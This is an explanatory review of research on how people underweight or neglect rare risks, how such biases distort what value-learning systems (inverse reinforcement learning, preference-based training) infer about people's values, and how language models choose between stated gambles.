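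Small samples give the correct frequency on average, so the effect of missing events is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 people each draw ten times from an option with a 5% event. About 600 of them never see it, 315 see it once, 75 see it twice, and a dozen or so see it more often. Together they see it about 500 times in 10,000 draws, which is the correct 5%. But no individual sees a frequency of 5%. The majority see 0%, and the rest see at least 10%, because one occurrence in ten draws is 10%.

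More draws reduce the imbalance without removing it. Hertwig and colleagues consider 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where a rare event has a 10% chance on each draw. On average, a person would see the event twice. They calculate that 285 people would see it exactly twice, 392 would see it less often, and 323 would see it more often.

For very rare events the imbalance is extreme. With a 1-in-1,000 event and 20 draws, 98% of people see nothing. The other 2% see it at least once in 20 draws, which is at least 50 times too often. Experience alone could therefore divide a population into people who ignore a risk and people who exaggerate it. (It can't be the whole reason why the bidders in McClelland's insurance experiments divided this way, because they knew the odds.)

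People's choices follow the outcomes they happened to see. Of the 25 students who sampled a button with a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 never saw the 32. Only one of the 19 who saw it less often than expected chose that button, compared with four of the six who saw it at least as often as expected. These numbers are small, but the pooled data show the same pattern. When people had missed a possible outcome, 89% of their choices went to the option with the higher average in their own sample.

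De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, call the complete neglect of a rare event the "Black Swan effect". A student who has seen seven zeros in a row neglects the rare payoff because, as far as they know, the button never pays anything, not because they give the payoff a low decision weight. The student is like someone who declines a precaution because they have never heard of the hazard.

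Outside the laboratory, people seldom get free practice draws and usually learn about a risk by taking it. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) reviews experiments in which people choose repeatedly and see the result each time. In one, people choose between losing 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. People who have only read the description prefer the sure loss, but the preference reverses in fewer than five rounds, and most people act as if they believe "it won't happen to me". Four rounds contain no large loss 81% of the time, so for most people the first few rounds would seem to confirm this belief.

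### What remains when people see a fair sample

Missing the rare event can't explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap when they looked only at 3,681 choices in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities, so that a 10% event had come up between 9% and 11% of the time.

They also reviewed experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times. The average gap in these was 14.8 points. This is above the overall average of 9.7 but below the usual gap of about 20 for choices with a safe option, which most studies in the field use. Correcting the sample therefore seems to shrink the gap but not eliminate it.

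One possible reason is that people give more weight to what they saw last. A rare event is less likely than a common one to be among the last few outcomes, so it would lose influence even in a perfectly representative sample. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues later reviewed, ten found that late draws counted for more, two found that early draws did, and nine found neither effect.

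Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes in a single experiment. They asked 198 people to value gambles such as a 10% chance of £16. One group read the probabilities. The others learned them by turning over cards from a deck of 40, in which the mix of two colours matched the probabilities of the two prizes:

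- One group saw all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen when they chose.
- Another group also saw the whole deck and knew it, but had no record.
- A third group had the record but didn't know that the 40 cards were the whole deck.
- The last group saw only 18 cards, so the rare colour came up either too often or too seldom.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing the rare colour too seldom was the only cause with a statistically significant effect by itself. Cubitt and colleagues estimated decision weights and found that people who had seen the whole deck generally overweighted rare events, as did people who read the probabilities. The group without a record gave significantly less weight to a 2.5% chance of winning than the group that read the probabilities did, so memory may contribute a little.

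These results suggest that people who learn from experience have the usual tendency to overweight rare events, but unrepresentative samples hide it.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) point out in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that even a representative sample gives people less information than a stated probability. Suppose a manager can keep an old product that earns 2 million dollars or launch a new one that earns 12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 6. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% therefore knows that the new product is better on average. Another manager has seen one success in five similar launches. That is also 20%, but if this manager began by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is still a 26% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 6. The second manager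 has more reason to keep the old product.

Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers. One group drew their own samples, a second read a record of somebody else's draws, and a third read the same frequencies presented as known probabilities. The difference between reading a record and reading a probability accounted for about a third of the gap between the first and third groups. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), covered in a later section, makes a similar comparison of descriptions and outcome histories for language models.

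They also fitted the 1992 weighting curve, whose parameter rises above 1 when people underweight small probabilities. The estimates were 0.78 for known probabilities, 0.94 for other people's samples and 1.22 for people's own samples. The last estimate suggests that people underweight rare events even after seeing them, contrary to what Cubitt and colleagues found. But its 95% confidence interval is 0.97 to 1.64, so the data are also compatible with no underweighting.

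More recent experiments found the reverse of the usual gap. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) gave 219 students 108 problems each. Choices consistent with overweighting were more common among students who sampled (55%) than among those who read descriptions (49%). Tiede and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to heavier sampling, with a median of 13 draws per option, and partly to their problems, most of which had two risky options. They then fitted the same curve to the frequencies students had seen. The parameter was 0.62 for sampled options and 0.81 for described ones, which means more overweighting from experience. A second experiment gave similar estimates.

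A third group of students chose between one described option and one sampled option, and Tiede and colleagues found no reliable difference between the weights for the two options. The weight people give to a rare event may therefore depend on how they learned about the alternative as well as how they learned about the event itself.

The estimates may disagree partly because a weighting curve poorly describes what people do while they sample. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated decision-makers who have no weighting curve and only follow rules for searching and comparing. Some of them compare the options round by round. Suppose such a person draws once from each button, notes which result is higher, and repeats this ten times. Typically, the sure 3 beats the 10% chance of 32 in nine of the ten rounds, so the person chooses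 the 3, and would do so even if the prize were 32,000. A person who instead adds up the results gets 32 from the gamble and 30 from the sure option, and chooses the gamble.

Both people have seen the rare event exactly as often as expected from its probability, and neither misjudges that probability. But a researcher who fitted a weighting curve to the first person's choices would conclude that this person underweights rare events. In the simulations, comparing round by round while switching often between the buttons produced apparent underweighting, and comparing totals produced apparent overweighting.

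There is a similar dispute about why people underweight rare events in repeated choices with feedback. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes two explanations. Studies of average behaviour suggest that people rely on a small sample of their past experiences. Studies of individuals suggest instead that a sizeable minority are extremely short-sighted and pull the average down. If the second explanation is right, the average again describes few of the people studied.

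### When beliefs and choices seem to conflict

People can overestimate the probability of an event and still choose as if they underweight it, so asking them how likely they think the event is may not avoid these difficulties.

In 2009, Barron and Yechiam gave people a repeated choice between losing 3 points for sure and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost the same amount on average. People chose the gamble most of the time, as if they underweighted the large loss. Yet when asked, they put the chance of that loss at about 25%. If they believed this, they should have expected to lose an average of 5 points a round by gambling, and so chosen the sure loss.

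Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same result in three experiments with 412 people in total. They suggest that it arises because people look for patterns in random outcomes, as about three-quarters of those whose estimates they analysed seemed to do. These people thought another large loss was unlikely just after one had happened, but increasingly felt that one was due as the harmless rounds went on.

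People who think this way gamble when they expect a harmless round and decline when they expect a loss. They expect a harmless round most of the time, so they usually gamble, which looks like underweighting. Their estimates rise and fall with the sequence. Because the estimates can be further above 15% than below it, their average is too high.

Szollosi and colleagues conclude that participants' choices were roughly consistent with their beliefs, but that their beliefs about how the outcomes arose were wrong. 83% of participants gambled less when their estimates were higher. Participants also remembered the overall frequency fairly well. When asked at the end how many times the rare outcome had occurred, they said about 15 on average, and the true number was 18. Their answers about the whole history were therefore more accurate than their answers about the next round.

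### What counts as rare

In most of this research, a "rare" event is one with a probability of 20% or less. Hertwig and colleagues introduced this definition and called it somewhat arbitrary. Wulff and colleagues agree, and add that there is no evidence that people treat a 19% chance differently from a 21% chance.

The smallest probability in the original experiment was 2.5%, and Cubitt and colleagues tested none lower. That is 250 times as likely as a 1-in-10,000 accident and 25,000 times as likely as a one-in-a-million one. The sampling arithmetic applies at any probability, so we can be confident that hardly anyone has personally experienced a one-in-a-million event. But we have to extrapolate to say how people weigh such an event once they have seen or heard of it.

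Another gap in the evidence is how people respond to severe losses, because laboratory losses are a few cents or dollars. *Coping with Rare and Extreme Events* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that little is known about how people or animals respond to extreme events with a probability below 2%. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, rats strongly avoided options that occasionally led to an extreme loss. If people do the same, living through a real catastrophe might have a lasting influence on them, and the underweighting of small laboratory losses would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

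People also often have both a description and experience of the same risk. The person who declines to pay 10 dollars may have read that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 and also gone years without one. Tiede and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with both kinds of information relied mainly on experience. If that holds for much rarer events, stating the odds would not offset years in which nothing went wrong.

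## What a learner concludes from such choices

A person who refuses to pay 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident may still care a great deal about the accident. Suppose it would be as bad for them as losing 5 million dollars, and that each dollar matters to them as much as the last. The expected loss is then 500 dollars, 50 times the price of the precaution. They refuse anyway because they ignore chances that small.

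A learner that assumes expected utility cannot represent neglect of tiny probabilities. It infers that anyone who refuses the offer regards the accident as less bad than losing 100,000 dollars. It will then refuse more offers of the same kind, as the person does. But suppose the same accident later has a 10% chance of happening, and 20,000 dollars would prevent it. The learner puts the expected loss below 10,000 dollars and refuses again. The true expected loss is 500,000 dollars, and the person, who doesn't ignore a 10% chance, would want to pay.

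This learner gives the 10% chance its full weight, so it hasn't copied the neglect. But the neglect has led it to misjudge how bad the accident is, and it uses that false estimate even for decisions in which the person would neglect nothing.

### How large the error gets

A person whose decision weight for a chance p is w(p) will pay up to w(p) × L to remove that chance of a loss L. A learner that assumes expected utility divides the payment by p, so it infers a loss of L × w(p)/p. If the weight is zero, the inferred loss is zero, however large L is. The limit of 100,000 dollars in the example only reflects the price offered. It drops to 10,000 dollars if the person also refuses to pay 1 dollar, and to 100 dollars if they refuse to pay 1 cent.

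Adding noise to the model delays the error but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a learner starts by treating two values for the accident, 5 million dollars and 50,000 dollars, as equally likely. It uses the logistic choice rule with enough noise that people turn down a net gain of 490 dollars 27% of the time. The probability of a refusal is then 27% if the accident is worth 5 million dollars and 50% if it is worth 50,000. After one refusal, the odds favour the lower value by only 1.9 to 1, but after ten they favour it by about 500 to 1.

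When people overweight small risks, the learner makes the opposite error. Someone who considers the accident as bad as losing 100,000 dollars, and gives a 1-in-10,000 chance a weight of 0.0145, the figure from Prelec's curve, will pay up to about 1,450 dollars for the precaution. The learner infers a loss of about 14.5 million dollars. If the chance later rises to 10%, the learner will spend up to 1.45 million dollars to remove it, although the expected loss is 10,000 dollars and the person would pay only about 18,000.

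A system that served both people would conclude that the second minds the accident at least 145 times as much as the first, when in fact the first minds it 50 times as much as the second.

### Copying choices and inferring values

A system could instead imitate the person, by learning to predict what they would do in each situation and then doing it. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require the assumption that people choose well. An imitator does inherit the neglect. It refuses the 10-dollar precaution because the person would, without estimating how bad the accident is. It will also pay the 20,000 dollars if its training data include choices about 10% risks, but without such data it has little basis for predicting what the person would do.

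That limitation is the main reason for inferring values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that designers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system has to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable. Economists infer preferences for similar reasons. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little for anyone to extrapolate from past changes, so the researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict the effects of rates Denmark had never tried.

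The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The inferred preferences reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using them improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. If travellers ignore the tiny accident risk on each trip, a learner that assumes they maximise expected utility would infer that they care little about safety. The routes it recommended would still resemble the ones they choose, so the error might go unnoticed until someone used the same estimates to decide, for example, how cautiously a self-driving car should overtake.

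A false value therefore does the most damage in unfamiliar situations, which are where inferred values are supposed to be most useful. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify even small differences between the learned reward function and the true one. They measure errors in the reward function itself because there is no general limit on how badly a system might perform in an unspecified environment.

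A third kind of learner fits a weighting function alongside the values. If it succeeds, it finds that the accident is as bad as losing 5 million dollars and that the person gives a 1-in-10,000 chance no weight. The three learners would respond differently to the two offers:

| Learner | $10 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance | $20,000 to remove a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates choices | Refuses | Pays, if it has seen similar choices |
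| Infers values, assuming expected utility | Refuses | Refuses |
| Infers both values and weights correctly | Depends on the designer | Pays |

The third learner's response to the small risk depends on whether the designer tells it to plan with the weight the person gives that risk or with the actual probability. This is an ethical choice, and the data don't determine the answer.

### Learners that use prospect theory

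The obvious way to build the third kind of learner is to take the weighting curve from prospect theory. For a person who neglects small risks, this makes the error worse. The usual curves give a 1-in-10,000 chance more weight than its probability, so a refusal implies that the accident is even less bad than expected utility suggests:

| Assumption about a 1-in-10,000 chance | Decision weight | Most the accident could be worth, given the refusal |
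|---|---|---|
| Prelec's curve (α = 0.65) | 0.0145 | $690 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses (δ = 0.69) | 0.0017 | $5,800 |
| Expected utility | 0.0001 | $100,000 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve, bent the other way (δ = 1.22) | 0.000013 | $760,000 |
| Neglect | 0 | No limit |

The fourth row uses the value that Klingebiel and Zhu estimated for people who had drawn their own samples. Even with that much underweighting, the limit is far below the true 5 million dollars. A learner avoids a false conclusion only if it allows for a weight of zero or very close to zero, in which case it concludes nothing about the accident from the refusal.

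Researchers have built several learners of this type, nearly all for people who overweight rare events. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) inferred the parameters of a decision-maker who judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tested the method on a simple grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which used a real company's prices and travel times. Their model mostly distorts the value of outcomes, and it can distort probabilities only when there are two possible events.

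*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested prospect theory on 30 online participants, who were asked to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light meant a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most participants said they would stop. A prospect-theory model predicted this better than a noisily rational one, and in that model, the caution came partly from overestimating the chance that the light would turn red.

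In a second task, people and a robot stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for sure. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and again the prospect-theory model predicted their choices better. But with the 1992 median estimates for gains, prospect theory predicts the opposite choice, because it gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and so values the unstable tower above the sure 20 points. The model of Kwon and colleagues could still fit the data because its parameters were free. It could account for people's caution by lowering the weight of the 20% chance or by making large prizes less valuable, and a single type of choice isn't enough to tell which change is right.

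This matters less for Kwon and colleagues than for value learning, because they wanted to predict what a human partner would do next. Their robot had to be given the rewards and probabilities in advance. Ten people who built towers with a robot finished faster when it predicted their choices with the prospect-theory model, because the two reached for the same cup less often.

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, simulated two agents leaving a room by different doors without colliding, and generated 100 pairs of paths. Their learner estimated both the agents' rewards and the parameter of their weighting curve. Its estimated rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard method. The task was easy because the learner used the same weighting formula as the simulated agents. The standard method also lacked the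 learner's model of how the agents predict each other's moves, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the weighting curve.

### A test in robot navigation

Tung and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. In each scene the robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times to sample its possible outcomes, which they scored on five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, and two learners estimated from these comparisons how much the users cared about each feature. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other fitted the parameters of prospect theory along with the users' values.

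When the simulated users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner stayed at a higher error. When the users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters, which model a bias these users didn't have, slowed its learning.

These results support the claim that a learner infers distorted values when its model of the user is wrong. They provide little evidence about neglect, because no humans took part and the simulated users overweighted rare events. Tung and colleagues also measured error by comparing the learner's action with the one the simulated user would have chosen. A learner can do well on that measure by predicting the user's exaggerated caution, so a good score doesn't prove that it separated the caution from the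 values.

The 50 runs per action cause a further problem. If an action leads to a collision 1 time in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that none of its 50 runs contains one. The simulated user then compares the actions as if a collision were impossible. If a run does contain a collision, the probability appears to be at least 2%, which is at least 20 times too high. People who learn about risks from small samples are subject to the same distortion, but here it comes from the simulator. No choice in the experiment is therefore based on an estimated probability between zero and 2%, the range where neglect would matter most.

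### When a wrong model is worse than none

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied a wider range of biases. They used simulated people, partly because nobody can check a learner's inference against a real person's reward function. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead one part at a time to make the simulated people short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses and so on. They then measured how much probability a learner assigned to the true reward function after watching each simulated person act.

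A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy often did very badly. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one example, which resembles the precaution case, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner assumes they considered both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

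When the learner had the correct model of their bias, some biased people were easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who differ in whether they care about speed. Drivers who plan far ahead merge into the same gap either way, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. Short-sighted drivers try to overtake if they want speed and merge if they don't care about it. In the simulation, watching the far-sighted driver removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty among four possible reward functions, while watching the most short-sighted one removed about half.

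A bias helps a learner infer people's values if it makes their behaviour depend more on those values. Overweighting a rare accident does this, because small differences in how bad people consider the accident lead to large differences in what they will pay to avoid it. Neglect makes their choices less informative, because people who ignore the accident behave the same way however bad they consider it.

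Chan and colleagues didn't simulate neglect directly. Their "prospect" bias changes only the value of outcomes, so the closest they came is a model of the *illusion of control*, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. It raises each probability to a power n, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When n is above 1, the probabilities of unlikely outcomes shrink. With n at 2, a 1-in-10,000 chance becomes about 1 in 100 million, so a 5-million-dollar accident seems to have an expected cost of 5 cents, and the person refuses to pay 10 dollars to prevent it. A 10% chance becomes about 1.2%, which gives an expected cost of 61,000 dollars, so the person accepts the 20,000-dollar precaution. The model therefore reproduces both choices. But the version that helped the learner most had n at 0.1, an extreme form of overweighting that turns a 1-in-10,000 chance into about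 28%.

The model of a bias needn't be exact. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed people's errors were random. Hong and colleagues studied errors in the model of choice more generally. They first showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the model can lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward function. However, the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

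Under milder assumptions, they prove that the average squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times a measure of how far the model is from the person's real behaviour, where c describes how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the person's values. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Simulations of short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about how the world works, run in simple environments, agreed with this result, as did an experiment with human demonstrations.

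The guarantee doesn't extend to neglect. If someone ignores the accident, the probability that they refuse is the same no matter how bad the accident would be for them. No positive c then satisfies the assumption, and as c approaches zero, the upper limit on the error grows to infinity. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward function. They treat whether the data do so as a separate problem, but it is the main problem for a neglected risk.

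### Separating the weight from the value

Economists call this problem *identification*, the question of whether the available data could, in principle, single out one explanation among rivals. Data on a single risk can't, because the learner can infer only the product of the weight and the loss from the payment. To separate the weight from the loss, the learner has to vary the outcome and the probability independently.

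Suppose the learner first keeps the probability at 10%. The person would pay up to 170 dollars to avoid a 10% chance of losing 1,000 dollars, and up to 850,000 dollars to avoid a 10% chance of the accident. Whatever weight the person gives to 10%, it scales both payments by the same factor, so it cancels out when the learner compares them. The learner concludes that the accident is 5,000 times as bad as losing 1,000 dollars, which is equivalent to a loss of 5 million dollars.

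Next, the learner keeps the accident fixed and changes its probability. Dividing 850,000 dollars by 5 million gives a weight of 0.17 for a 10% chance. If the person would pay 200,000 dollars to avoid a 1% chance, its weight is 0.04. If they would pay nothing to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance, its weight is zero. The learner has then correctly discovered both the person's neglect of tiny probabilities and the value they place on avoiding the accident.

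The first step fails if the learner has only choices about 1-in-10,000 risks. At those odds, the person pays nothing to avoid either losing 1,000 dollars or having the accident, so the learner can't tell how bad the accident is relative to the loss. Asking about worse accidents doesn't help, because the person would pay nothing to avoid those either. The learner has to infer the value from choices in which the accident is likely enough for the person to take it seriously.

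Such choices can be hard to find. People seldom face a 10% chance of a fatal crash or a house fire, and nobody has had to decide how much to pay to avoid a 10% chance of an asteroid strike. For outcomes that are always improbable, a learner may have to rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

The method also assumes that a 10% chance carries the same weight for an accident as for a loss of money. The electric shock experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee suggests otherwise. If dread raised the weight of a 10% chance of an accident to 0.5, the person would pay up to 2.5 million dollars to remove it. The learner, using the weight from cash losses, would infer that the accident was as bad as losing 14.7 million dollars.

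Even so, one or two choices about a larger risk can reveal how much a person values avoiding an accident, provided the learner considers neglect possible from the start. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to four combinations: avoiding the accident is worth either 5 million dollars or 50,000 to the person, and the person either neglects tiny chances or follows expected utility. Suppose also that the person never chooses by mistake. If they refuse the 10-dollar precaution, the learner can rule out only the combination in which they follow expected utility and value avoiding the accident at 5 million. The probability of the higher value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and it stays there even after a thousand more refusals. If the person then agrees to pay 20,000 dollars to remove a 10% chance of the accident, the learner can rule out the lower value too and conclude that they care a great deal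 about the accident but neglect small chances of it.

### Differences that people don't notice

Some people refuse because they never noticed the risk, and their choices can mislead a learner in much the same way. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) illustrates the general problem with a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot unaware of this limitation concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging.

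Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this problem for the pairwise comparisons that companies use to train chatbots. When people choose each of two answers about half the time, the standard method infers that the answers are about equally good. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", in which one answer is much better but the difference is difficult to see. An answer might contain a subtle but dangerous error, for example. The model is:

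log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default covers habits and surface features that affect the choice independently of the values. If the default is zero, a value difference of 2 with an attention of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.2, so people choose the better answer 55% of the time. A value difference of 0.2 with an attention of 1 gives the same 55%. A learner can't distinguish the two cases however many choices it observes, because attention and the value difference affect the choices only through their product.

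Unequal attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The standard method gives each answer a single score, which has to fit all three results. The lopsided result between B and C raises B's score slightly above A's, so the method ranks B first.

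When attention is zero, the choice depends entirely on the default and carries no information about value. This is the closest counterpart in Xing's model to a decision weight of zero. In the precaution case the default is to keep the money, so a person who never thinks about the accident always refuses to pay, which looks to the learner like a strong preference. Zero attention differs from zero decision weight, though, because some people read the exact probability of a loss, understand it and still pay nothing.

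Xing tested one prediction of the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. If attention varies between pairs, the results should contain more circular patterns (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) than chance would produce. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant but small, and it might have another cause, because the votes combine many people and questions.

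A second dataset suggests that response times could help. In it, 25 people repeatedly judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar they thought was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Their response times showed more, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But this signal could mislead a learner about neglected risks. Someone who never thinks about the accident will probably refuse the precaution quickly, and a learner that treats speed as a sign of a large difference would become even more confident that they don't care.

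### Explanations that fit every choice

The method for separating weights from values assumes that people care about accidents themselves and not about the chances of them, and no choice can confirm this. Suppose instead that a person wants to avoid unease, and that a 10% chance of an accident makes them very uneasy while a 1-in-10,000 chance causes them no unease. Then they aren't neglecting the small probability. They pay what removing the unease is worth to them, and expected utility describes their choices perfectly.

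Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such alternatives always exist. One of their constructions gives the person one point for doing whatever they actually do, and assumes that they always pick the option with the most points. On this account, the person values refusing cheap precautions against tiny risks and buying expensive ones against large risks. A system that adopted this account would behave like an imitator, because it would have inferred that the person's existing behaviour was ideal.

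Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a milder ambiguity long known in inverse reinforcement learning. If people choose perfectly, a system can learn what they want, apart from the scale of the rewards, by watching them in enough different environments, but more environments may not help if their rationality is unknown. Without further assumptions, the system can't rule out that whatever it does will be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest taking those assumptions from the standards people use to judge irrationality, which must be partly shared because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

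Choices about the future raise a similar problem. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people whose preferences shift over time, such as someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then goes home instead. They prove that a learner generally can't infer enough from such people's behaviour to work out the best course of action, even if it has unlimited data and knows exactly how those people discount the future.

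Pooling many people's choices creates a further obstacle, because the share of people who choose each option doesn't always reveal how preferences vary across the population. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that it does if everyone follows expected utility. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that this also holds for one alternative theory, in which people particularly dislike outcomes that disappoint them, but not for a broader class of theories. In *weighted expected utility*, which attaches a weight to each prize, it holds with three possible prizes but not with four or more. Lin doesn't examine the weighting curves of prospect theory, so the paper doesn't establish whether it holds for them.

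Lin's simplest counterexample works by swapping parts of two people's preferences, and the same trick works in the precaution case. Imagine two populations that receive both offers, 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance and 20,000 dollars to remove a 10% chance:

- In the first, half the people value the accident at 5 million dollars but neglect small chances, so they accept only the second offer. The other half follow expected utility and value the accident at 150,000 dollars, so they accept only the first.
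- In the second, everyone follows expected utility. Half value the accident at 5 million dollars and accept both offers, and half value it at 50,000 dollars and refuse both.

In each population, exactly half the people accept each offer. A learner that sees only these totals can't tell whether half the population neglects small risks or nobody does. If the data record who made each choice, the difference is obvious, because in the first population nobody gives the same answer twice.

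## Do language models treat small probabilities as people do?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly imitate people and partly learn their values. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then adjust it to give answers that people like. Either step could lead the model to treat small probabilities as people do. A user who asks whether to pay 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident might then get advice that ignores or exaggerates that chance.

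The language models that researchers have tested generally don't treat probabilities as people do. Those trained to reason step by step mostly choose by expected value when given the odds. Other models often depart from expected value, but rarely for the same reasons as people. But almost all of this evidence concerns probabilities of 10% or more.

### Three ways to inherit the pattern

A model could learn to treat small probabilities as people do from the text it is trained to predict. Human writing contains many reactions to risk, such as complaints about insurance premiums and reassurances that something will never happen. But it also includes statistics textbooks and articles about prospect theory, so a model could learn to copy the human pattern, avoid it or only describe it.

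There is slight evidence that models can learn something similar from text alone. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked a *base model*, one that had only learned to predict text, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. Its ratings rose steeply for small sums and then levelled off, as people's do, but to a greater degree. Unlike people, it rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. These ratings concern amounts of money, though, not probabilities.

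Human ratings could also pass on the pattern. If raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback prefer an answer that tells the user not to worry about a 1-in-10,000 accident, the model learns to dismiss such risks. But raters may equally prefer the answer that recommends the precaution, because people often approve of advice they wouldn't follow.

Finally, the distortion could come from the training objective, the formula that determines how to change the model in response to feedback. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) argues that some common objectives already contain a human-like distortion of probability. The argument concerns the probability that a model produces a given word, not the chance of an accident.

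### Choices between stated gambles

One of the broadest comparisons with people, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, covered 20 models and 360 participants, but only three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100 dollars, or a 34% chance of 96 dollars
- an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars, or 3,500 dollars for sure
- a 10% chance of 7 dollars, or a 20% chance of 4 dollars

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, and they asked every question ten times. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent who always picks the option with the higher expected value.

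Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, behaved much like this agent. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models didn't resemble people much either. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most human-like of the leading models, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human answers.

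Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain why some language models follow expected value more closely than others. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed it far more closely than the conversational version did. Two other open models showed the same contrast. For one of them, Olmo 3, the researchers also tested versions from successive stages of training and found that learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers had no systematic effect. They suspect that the two types of model diverge earlier, when they learn to copy example answers. If so, preference ratings are not the main reason conversational models depart from expected value, at least in the Olmo 3 family.

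More recent models also tend to follow expected value. Marks and Vollberg offered nine models choices between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble. Five, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average, and at most 10% when it was worse. When the two options were equal, most models preferred the sure sum. The models showed little of people's aversion to losses, with a loss counting 0.9 to 1.6 times as much as an equal gain, compared with 2.25 times for Tversky and Kahneman's students. Marks and Vollberg point out that a system that simply maximises expected returns may take gambles its user would find unacceptable.

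A model that chooses well between gambles could still give bad advice to the person who refused the precaution, if it inferred from the refusal that the accident wouldn't matter much to them. The studies of gambles don't test for this, because they give the model the value of every outcome.

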